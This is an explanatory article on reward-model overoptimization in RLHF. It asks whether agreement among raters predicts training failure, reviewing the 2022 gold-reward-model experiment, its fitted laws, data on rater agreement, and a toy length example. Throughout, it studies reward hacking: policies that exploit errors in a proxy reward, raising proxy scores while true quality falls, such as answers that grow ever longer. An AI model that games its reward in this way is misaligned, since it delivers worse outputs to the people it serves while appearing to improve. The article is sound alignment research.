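# Reward overoptimization under noise-free labels, and what it shows about predicting training failure from rater agreement

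## Rater agreement, reward models and the prediction at issue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates what the raters want, enough optimization can make the responses worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

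Overoptimization happens even when the labels contain no disagreement, so the contradictions common among raters cannot fully explain a reward model's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a large reward model that labeled every comparison consistently. Smaller reward models trained on those labels still failed under optimization. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) similarly describes a toy example in which even an ideal annotator does not yield an optimal reward model. These results make it less clear how well rater agreement can predict the risk of failure.

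In these experiments, the gold reward model is a fixed model that supplies the labels and whose score counts as the true reward. The proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy is the language model that developers optimize against the proxy. Labels are noise-free if the response with the higher gold score is always preferred, and the flip rate is the share of labels that contradict the gold ordering. Overoptimization means that the gold score falls while the proxy score rises. If the gold score stops rising but doesn't fall, it has plateaued.

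Reward hacking is a looser term than overoptimization. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses it for any behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way the developer would not endorse, and treats overoptimization as the measurable part. Without a gold model, measuring overoptimization requires a stand-in for true quality. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a second language model as judge and found that the proxy reward rose while the policy's win rate fell.

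### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Raters supply choices, not numbers. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

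Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training then minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the choices that raters actually made. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected one y_l, this is the pairwise logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If a reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, its loss on that pair is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are tied and 1.31 if the rejected response scores 1 point higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. This is why Gao and colleagues recentred their reward models before comparing them.

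The Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement among raters. If three quarters of raters prefer response A to response B, and the training data keep every vote, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.1, so the split carries information about how much better A is. In practice, much of this information is lost. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers commonly reduce the votes on a comparison to a majority label. Its reward models, whether trained on majority labels or on all the individual votes, assigned about as large a reward difference to contested pairs as to pairs on which raters agreed.

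### Two ways of optimizing against it

The simplest method is best-of-n: sample n responses from the policy and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The policy's weights stay as they were, but the distribution of responses that come out has shifted, and the KL divergence measures the shift in nats. For best-of-n it has a closed form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by giving each response a rank v, the share of the starting policy's responses that score below it. The rank of a single random response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of n has density n·v^(n−1). Integrating n·v^(n−1) · log(n·v^(n−1)) from 0 to 1 gives the formula. Its value is 0.19 nats at n = 2 and about 5.9 nats (6.91 − 1.00) at n = 1,000.

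After that, increasing the divergence further takes many more samples. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach about 10 nats. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU hours. The formula also slightly overstates the divergence, because it treats scores as continuous, whereas a language model can produce the same response twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence.

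Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes many small updates that raise the probability of well-scored responses, and it can therefore end up favouring responses that the starting policy almost never gave. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the start. For a prompt q and response a, the reward becomes

R(q, a) − β log[π(a|q) / π_init(a|q)]

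where π is the current policy, π_init the starting one and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to home.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same label. It is simple to interpret but easy to inflate. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should use a person's stored preferences, includes a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Someone who accepted every item without reading it would have agreed with the second annotator just as often, so the figure is no evidence that the two annotators can spot a bad item.

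Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the frequencies with which the two raters use each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example above it is exactly 0. On another of the *PairPref* checks, observed agreement was 97.75% and chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010.

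Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, with α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can penalize large differences on a scale more than small ones. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) writes alpha in the same form as kappa, which is a reasonable simplification for unordered labels. Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to more than two raters, and weighted kappa penalizes large differences more than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a preference dataset with about 1,000 annotators, uses weighted kappa for its ordinal scores.

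For pairwise preferences without ties, if the first and second positions win equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa reduces to 2p_o − 1. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, reports 56.0% pairwise agreement and an alpha of 0.118, close to the 0.12 this formula gives.

### From flip rate to agreement

Experiments with a gold model control the flip rate, while studies of human raters report agreement, so comparing them takes a conversion. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each of two raters independently gives the wrong one with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

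agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With balanced labels, kappa is then (1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.64 |
| 14.6% | 75.0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 35% | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.00 |

The flip rate in the first column is easy to confuse with the disagreement rate, which is 100% minus the agreement in the second. Coste and colleagues cite human disagreement of around 25% and simulate it by mislabelling 25% of the comparisons. Two raters who each err at that rate would disagree 37.5% of the time. Matching 75% agreement requires a flip rate of e = (1 − √(2 × 0.75 − 1))/2, or about 14.6%. The 62.5% agreement that their setting implies is still within the 60 to 75% they give as typical for human annotators, but near the bottom of that range.

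Real raters break the assumptions behind the formula, partly because comparisons differ in difficulty. If raters guess at random on half the comparisons and always judge the other half correctly, they agree 75% of the time and the average flip rate is 25%. More generally, 75% agreement is compatible with any average flip rate between 14.6% and 25%, provided that errors are independent and raters are right at least half the time on every comparison.

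The assumption that raters err independently is the weaker one. Two raters who make the same mistake on the same quarter of the comparisons agree every time, even though each has a flip rate of 25%. Agreement measures consistency, which indicates correctness only to the extent that raters do not share their errors. Majority voting can also make the labels that train the reward model more accurate than the agreement between individual raters would imply. If three independent raters each err 25% of the time, their majority label is wrong only 15.6% of the time.

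### How often human raters agree

Raters tend to agree only modestly on open-ended preference judgements, even when they are specialists. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared anonymized pieces of work and agreed 71% of the time, though they spent over an hour on each comparison on average. *AttuneBench* (2026), which concerns emotional intelligence in conversation, reports mean agreement of 57.6% across three pairs of raters, with kappas from −0.02 to 0.23. The most consistent pair agreed 62.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.23, close to what a flip rate of 25% would produce. Agreement was higher in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three raters judged 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52.

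People do not reliably repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between raters would remain however carefully they were recruited.

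In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Because they used a five-point scale, this rate does not mean that they agreed only as often as chance would predict. On 9.2% of the items where both the experts and the crowdworkers were unanimous within their own group, the two groups preferred opposite responses. Full agreement within a group therefore showed which response that group preferred, but did not establish that it was better.

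Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagree. Using every individual annotation, they computed weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They sorted the disagreements by cause and concluded that over 75% involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, so most were differences in taste rather than mistakes. The idea of a flip rate fits those comparisons poorly because they have no single correct label for a rater to flip.

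Some published figures are much higher, but they need to be read alongside the filtering and annotation procedures behind them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 over the 40,476 comparisons that remained after filtering. They collected three to five annotations for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), which reports an alpha of 0.701, the curators removed 15% of samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. In *HelpSteer2*, quality control that included at least two human reviews of each annotation raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Better instructions also helped in *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), where telling annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions raised the rate of non-disagreement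 on comparisons from 0.63 to 0.75.

The highest agreement rates come from a different kind of task. In *MKA* (2026), experts who checked professional work against factual rubrics gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time, on questions such as whether a computed value fell within tolerance. Language models used as annotators also agree with one another more than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP* (2025). A developer can therefore get near-perfect agreement by asking narrower questions, discarding contested items or replacing human raters with models, and there is no obvious reason to expect all three to affect the reward model in the same way.

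### Why agreement looks like a forecast

The idea that agreement predicts safe optimization has a plausible mechanism behind it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that a reward model trained on noisy labels memorizes the errors, and that the policy then amplifies them into reward hacking. They split the expected training loss on an input x into two parts:

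expected loss = (1 − ρ(x)) × (loss against the true preference) + ρ(x) × (loss against wrong labels)

ρ(x) is the probability that the label is wrong. As it goes to zero, the second part vanishes and training targets only the true preference. If high agreement indicates a small ρ, it also indicates a reward model with fewer errors for the policy to find. By the same reasoning, some existing datasets look alarming. An automatic error detector flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, compared with 3.58% of HelpSteer. These flags are estimates, not observed disagreements between raters.

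Noise also makes a bad reward model harder to detect. If 25% of labels are flipped, even a perfect reward model would match only 75% of held-out labels, so its measured accuracy might be no higher than that of a mediocre model on cleaner data.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also provides some empirical support, reporting that reward models improved substantially across benchmarks when they learned from verified preference data with clear annotation protocols. Those benchmarks test whether a model ranks fixed pairs correctly, which is not quite the same as testing how it behaves under optimization. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei proposes a broader version of the intuition, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The first of several conditions he lists for verifiability is that everyone agrees what good solutions are. Practice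 is also consistent with the intuition, since OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting labellers, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

### Three claims about agreement and failure

Here, "agreement" means rater agreement on the comparisons that train the reward model, and "failure" means overoptimization. The claim that agreement predicts safe training could mean any of the following, from strongest to weakest.

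1. Full agreement rules out failure. If raters never disagree, optimizing against the resulting reward model will not lower the true reward.
2. Once one knows the agreement, nothing else improves the forecast. In symbols, P(failure | A, Z) = P(failure | A), where A is agreement and Z is any other measurement, such as the size of the reward model, the number of comparisons or the KL divergence that the policy will reach. A measurement with this property is a sufficient predictor.
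3. Higher agreement goes with less failure, other things equal. Of two training runs that differ only in agreement, the one with more of it is less likely to fail, or fails later or less badly.

The claims are more independent than their order suggests. Agreement could be a sufficient predictor even if runs with full agreement always had a 30% chance of failure, as long as no other measurement helped predict which runs would fail. Higher agreement could also reduce failure, other things equal, even if it guaranteed nothing and a dozen other measurements mattered more.

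The claims also need different evidence. A single failure under full agreement would refute claim 1, although someone could still question whether one model that labels consistently is equivalent to many people who agree. A set of runs with identical agreement but different outcomes would count against claim 2 if some other measurement separated the failures from the successes. Testing claim 3 requires matched runs in which the experimenter changes the flip rate and keeps the models, prompts and amount of optimization fixed.

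## The 2022 experiment with a gold reward model and noise-free labels

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a developer can optimize against a learned reward before the true reward starts to fall. Measuring this with human raters is expensive because estimating a preference probability takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve requires measurements at many levels of optimization. A gold reward model can score any number of responses cheaply.

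### How the experiment worked

The experiment used the same setting as InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to follow written instructions. All the networks were from the GPT-3 family and were small even by 2022 standards. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters and had already gone through two passes of supervised training on demonstrations written by people.

1. The policy wrote two responses to the same prompt.
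2. The gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, scored both. The response with the higher score became the preferred one, without exception.
3. The researchers collected 100,000 comparisons in this way and held out 10% of them to measure how well the proxies predicted unseen labels.
4. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining comparisons.
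5. They optimized the policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO, and had the gold model score the responses that came out.

The gold model was twice the size of the largest proxy and 2,000 times the size of the smallest. Coste and colleagues say this choice imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which hardly did better than chance, and left them out of the fits.

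The labelling rule in step 2 makes the labels noise-free, but it also discards the size of the difference between the two gold scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice is close to 50–50 if the scores differ by 0.01 and close to certain if they differ by 3, yet the rule treats both preferences as certain. An alternative is to draw each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried this and "observed noisier results", but they give no figures, so their paper contains no usable comparison between clean and noisy labels.

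Noise-free labels don't determine how far apart the proxy's scores should be, because the logistic loss on a pair keeps falling as the score difference grows. The researchers corrected for this after training by rescaling each proxy's scores to match the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. This correction cannot affect best-of-n, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. They also divided the gold scores by their standard deviation and shifted them so that the starting policy's average was zero. A gold score of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

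For best-of-n, one pool of N responses per prompt is enough to estimate the expected gold score for every n up to N, without drawing fresh samples for each n. The responses are ranked by proxy score. In a random subset of n, the response ranked i-th from the bottom has the highest proxy score with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the estimate.

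### The two fitted laws

Averaged over prompts, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas described the curves well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. With R for the average gold score and a and b for fitted constants:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

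The constants differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy. In both formulas, a·d is the gain optimization would bring if the proxy were accurate, and the term with b is the loss caused by the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, the loss is b·d², which is b times the KL divergence. Because the gain grows only with the square root of the divergence, the loss eventually exceeds it if b is positive.

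The peaks follow from setting the derivative to zero. For best-of-n,

a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/2b and R = a²/4b

and for reinforcement learning,

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1) and R = b·d

After the peak, the best-of-n curve is back at zero when d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve comes down more slowly and reaches zero at d = exp(a/b), or about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the formula for the maximum best-of-n score. That is the distance at which the maximum occurs; its height is a²/4b.)

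Gao and colleagues chose these forms by testing them against the data rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning form cannot be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but this form extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, R = d(a − b·d^c), but it needed a third constant, and the best fits had a small c, which makes a power law nearly indistinguishable from a logarithm.

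Gao and colleagues plot their constants but do not list them, so a worked example has to use invented numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 1 for two proxies and that b is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other. Best-of-n would then give these gold scores:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score, b = 0.2 | Gold score, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
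| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. With b = 0.4, the peak is half as high and comes at d = 1.25, after only about 12 samples. A developer who stopped at n = 10 would find both proxies useful. At n = 60,000, the proxy with b = 0.2 still gives most of its benefit, but the one with b = 0.4 picks responses worse than a random sample from the starting policy. The two proxies could have been trained on the same labels.

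The peak is even more sensitive to b in reinforcement learning, because b appears inside an exponential in the formula for the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of 20 nats. Raising b to 0.5 moves the peak to 7.4 nats and lowers the gold score there to 1.36.

### Testing the laws on unseen data

Gao and colleagues settled on the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the gold scores well. Although n increased sixtyfold, d increased only from 2.4 to 3.2, about 30%, so the extrapolation was fairly short. The successful prediction is still better evidence for the law than a good fit to known data, particularly for a formula with two constants.

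The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. In the published version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say they chose its formula after seeing all the data. They fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest, which tests the constants but not the choice of formula.

They had less success modeling the proxy's own score. It rose roughly in proportion to d at high divergence, but a straight line did not fit well, and the fits they tried underestimated it when extrapolated. This is awkward in practice because a developer in real training sees the proxy score and not the gold score.

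*RePO* (2025), which proposes a method of preference training without a separate reward model, reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits its results accurately. It defines d as the average reward margin during training instead of the square root of the KL divergence, and it replaces the gold score with GPT-4's judgements of which response wins. This is some evidence that the rise and fall is not specific to one laboratory's setup, though a curve with two adjustable constants will fit many results that rise and then fall.

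Results on individual prompts can differ sharply from the averages. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters. At n = 10, the selected response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a tornado, described as a swirling cloud of air full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34, which is the pattern expected from overoptimization. At n = 30,000, the response was a pothole, and both its proxy score (0.95) and its gold score (0.55) were the highest of the three. The gold model therefore scored a pothole above a sponge, the riddle's usual answer, and its scores count as the true reward only because the experiment defines them that way.

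### Larger proxies

Gao and colleagues fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. Larger proxies led to better gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and approximately linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same *a* for every proxy and vary only *b*. With both methods, *b* fell as proxies grew.

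At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives R = a whatever the value of b. Because a is the same for proxies of every size, their fitted curves all pass through the same point at 1 nat. Beyond it they spread out, and curves with a smaller b peak later and higher. If the fit is right, a proxy of 3 billion parameters and a much smaller one would give nearly the same results in a short training run, and the difference would appear only under heavier optimization. The formula is least reliable at small d, so the actual curves may not cross at exactly this point.

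Every proxy in this comparison learned from the same number of labels, with none flipped, so agreement cannot explain any of the difference between the curves. Model size explains the difference, and its effect is regular enough that the researchers could predict the peak gold score from the parameter count.

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues next varied the number of comparisons. They mainly used a proxy with 12 million parameters, but for best-of-n they tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The constants a and b changed less regularly than they had with proxy size, and the paper gives no formula for them.

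With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing, and their validation loss was barely below the 0.693 that comes from guessing. They may have needed more training steps rather than more labels. To check, the researchers compared four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons with one pass through 8,000, which takes the same number of steps.

| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement on guessing |
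|---|---|---|
| None (equal scores) | 0.693 | – |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Repeating comparisons produced about 7% of the improvement that new comparisons did. The extra passes did not change the gold score after optimization, whereas the score was substantially better with 8,000 distinct comparisons. So the 2,000 labels were nearly useless for this purpose, even though they were perfectly consistent and would have received the highest possible score for agreement.

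Larger proxies generally improved faster after the threshold but did not reach it noticeably earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the setup. The threshold may also be specific to the models of 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of noise-free comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score under best-of-n grew linearly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the linear fit explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes starting at 600, so a long flat stretch at the beginning is unlikely.

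Their law fills the gap that the 2022 paper left, at least for the height of the peak. Under the law, more data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.41, while going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 raises it by only 0.32, despite adding a hundred times as many new labels. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted nearly as well, at 99.0%, and Aouad and colleagues could separate the two statistically only with the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M fitted badly everywhere.

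### Larger policies and different optimizers

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy and did not find that the larger policy exploited the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold score, which measures how much the proxy overstates the gains, was also nearly the same. Results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy were similar. Two policy sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and Gao and colleagues call the evidence "very preliminary" in their online summary.

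The choice of optimizer mattered more, at least when optimization is measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n before reaching the same improvement or the same damage. This is probably because best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, with divergence growing only with log n, while each PPO update starts from the policy the previous update produced. In the PPO runs without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways that increase divergence without affecting either score. A limit of, say, 10 nats therefore allows a different amount of optimization for each method, so a safe limit for one is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

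The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

None of the reinforcement learning runs described so far penalized the policy for moving away from the starting policy. In separate runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the researchers varied the strength of such a penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. But at any given divergence the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty affected true quality in the same way as stopping early. The proxy score was higher at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. This result is discouraging because the penalty is a very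 common safeguard, though the researchers add that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move from the recent policy, and the researchers did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

Their formula also yields a prediction about retraining. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

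R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The improvement over a single stage is b·d·log k. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, at the single-stage peak of d = 4.48, four stages would add about 2.5 to a gold score of 1.79. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short. Under the formula, though, new labels would change the outcome greatly while being exactly as consistent as the old ones and differing only in which responses they compare.

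### Validation loss as a summary of proxy quality

Agreement was 100% in every run, but the outcomes ranged from proxies that had learned almost nothing to proxies that withstood a good deal of optimization. Full agreement therefore did not rule out failure in this experiment. Because agreement never varied, it could not predict the differences between runs, whereas proxy size, data size and the amount of optimization all improved the forecast. For the same reason, the experiment does not show whether lower agreement would have made the outcomes worse.

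Gao and colleagues considered validation loss as a better predictor. They hypothesized that two proxies with the same loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one was small and trained on many comparisons and the other was large and trained on few. This would be useful because a developer can compute the loss from held-out labels before optimization begins.

To check the hypothesis, they plotted validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 for many combinations of proxy size and data size, and called the result weak evidence for it. The plot covers only one level of optimization, where two proxies can have equal gold scores even if one is still improving and the other is well past its peak. The held-out comparisons also came from the same pool as the training data, so the loss measures accuracy on the kind of response the policy wrote before optimization.

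More recent evidence suggests that the hypothesis does not hold across different kinds of reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained proxies that compare two stories in words, using labels from a learned gold model of 32 billion parameters. Proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict matched more of the held-out gold labels than proxies that answered at once. Yet policies trained against the proxies that answered at once reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The researchers also trained the two kinds of proxy differently and measured accuracy instead of loss, so this is not a direct test of what Gao and colleagues proposed. But within a single training run, partly trained versions of a reasoning proxy also sometimes produced better policies than later, more accurate versions.

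## Why perfectly consistent labels still leave errors to exploit

The labels that Gao and colleagues used never contradicted the gold model, so their proxies' errors had other causes. There are four candidates.

1. Too few comparisons: the labels leave the order of many responses open, and the proxy's scores for those responses are partly guesswork.
2. Too little capacity: no setting of the proxy's parameters reproduces the gold reward.
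3. Poor coverage: the labelled responses do not resemble the ones that the optimized policy produces.
4. Order without size: a noise-free label shows which response has the higher gold score, but not by how much.

With real language models, all four are usually present at once, so they are hard to tell apart. They are easier to separate in a toy example where only the length of a response matters.

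### A reward that depends only on length

Let x be the length of a response, in hundreds of words, and let its gold reward be

gold(x) = x − x²/8

The gold reward has slope 1 − x/4, so it reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 4. At x = 8 it is back to 0, the same as for an empty response.

Suppose that all the training responses have lengths between 0 and 3. For a shorter response x and a longer one y, the difference in gold reward is

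gold(y) − gold(x) = (y − x)(1 − (x + y)/8)

Within this range x + y is at most 6, so the second factor is at least 1/4 and the longer response always wins. A linear proxy, r(x) = cx with c > 0, therefore fits every label. It also predicts every held-out label from the same range, so its validation accuracy is 100%. But a policy optimized against it will write longer and longer responses. With c = 1, increasing x from 4 to 8 raises the proxy score from 4 to 8 and lowers the gold score from 2 to 0.

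More labels from the same range do not help, because the proxy already agrees with all of them. In every noise-free comparison of two lengths between 0 and 3, the longer one wins. The wrong proxy even has a lower training loss than the gold reward. The line with slope 1 separates each pair by y − x, which is more than the gold reward does, and the logistic loss falls as the separation grows. Multiplying the gold reward by a constant doesn't change this, because a line with that constant as its slope still has a lower loss on every pair.

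Gao and colleagues use answer length as a hypothetical example of how a proxy can fail outside its training distribution. They add in a footnote that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

Giving the proxy more capacity is not enough either. If the proxy is a curve r(x) = ax − bx², with a and b positive, it can match the gold reward exactly, at a = 1 and b = 1/8. The curve peaks at half of a/b, and it scores the longer of two responses higher whenever their lengths, x and y, add up to less than a/b. In the training data, the longer response wins every comparison and the sums go up to 6, so any curve with a/b of at least 6 fits the labels, including curves that peak at 3, 4 or 400.

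Labels from the whole range between 0 and 8 do locate the peak. The longer response wins when the two lengths add up to less than 8 and loses when they add up to more, which fixes a/b at 8 and the peak at 4. The precision depends on the number of comparisons. If the sums closest to 8 in the data are 6 and 11, the peak could be anywhere between 3 and 5.5, and each new comparison with a sum between those two narrows the interval. Better coverage does not fix the linear proxy, though. If the lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the longer response wins half the time and the best line is flat, so optimizing against it neither helps nor harms.

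### What random labels reveal about size

Now suppose the labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, so the longer response wins more often when its lead in gold reward is larger.

| Lengths compared | Gold difference | Longer wins, random labels | Longer wins, noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.875 | 70.6% | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.625 | 65.1% | 100% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.375 | 59.3% | 100% |

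A developer can recover the differences by taking the log-odds of the frequencies. For example, 70.6% gives a difference of 0.875. With 1,000 labels per pair, the sampling error in each figure is about 0.07. The differences shrink by 0.25 at each step. No labelled response is longer than 3, but the fitted curve continues the pattern beyond that length, gaining another 0.125 from 3 to 4 and losing 0.125 from 4 to 5, so it peaks at 4.

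Two raters who drew their labels independently in this way would agree on only 52 to 58% of these comparisons. Yet their labels identify the right curve, while labels with 100% agreement are consistent with a peak anywhere from 3 upwards. This advantage depends on the proxy having the right form, because a line fitted to the random labels would still rise forever.

| Proxy | Labels | Training lengths | Result with unlimited labels |
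|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Noise-free | 0 to 3 | Score rises with length forever |
| Line | Noise-free | 0 to 8 | Score is flat |
| Line | Random | 0 to 3 | Score rises with length forever |
| Curve | Noise-free | 0 to 3 | Peak anywhere from 3 upwards |
| Curve | Noise-free | 0 to 8 | Peak at 4 |
| Curve | Random | 0 to 3 | Peak at 4 |

The same contrast holds for comparisons of whole sequences of actions. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, whereas comparisons with Boltzmann noise, which follows the same logistic rule as the Bradley–Terry model, also reveal their sizes. The paper cautions that many other kinds of noise lack this property. If 25% of labels are flipped regardless of the gold difference, the better response wins 75% of the time on every pair, so the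 frequencies contain no information about size. Coste and colleagues simulated this kind of noise.

Errors in the size of reward gaps affect only some optimization methods. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses to one prompt, so it picks the best response whenever the proxy ranks them all correctly, even if the gaps between the proxy's scores are badly wrong. Wahi (2026) makes a related point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* about a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but best-of-n against it causes no systematic decline.

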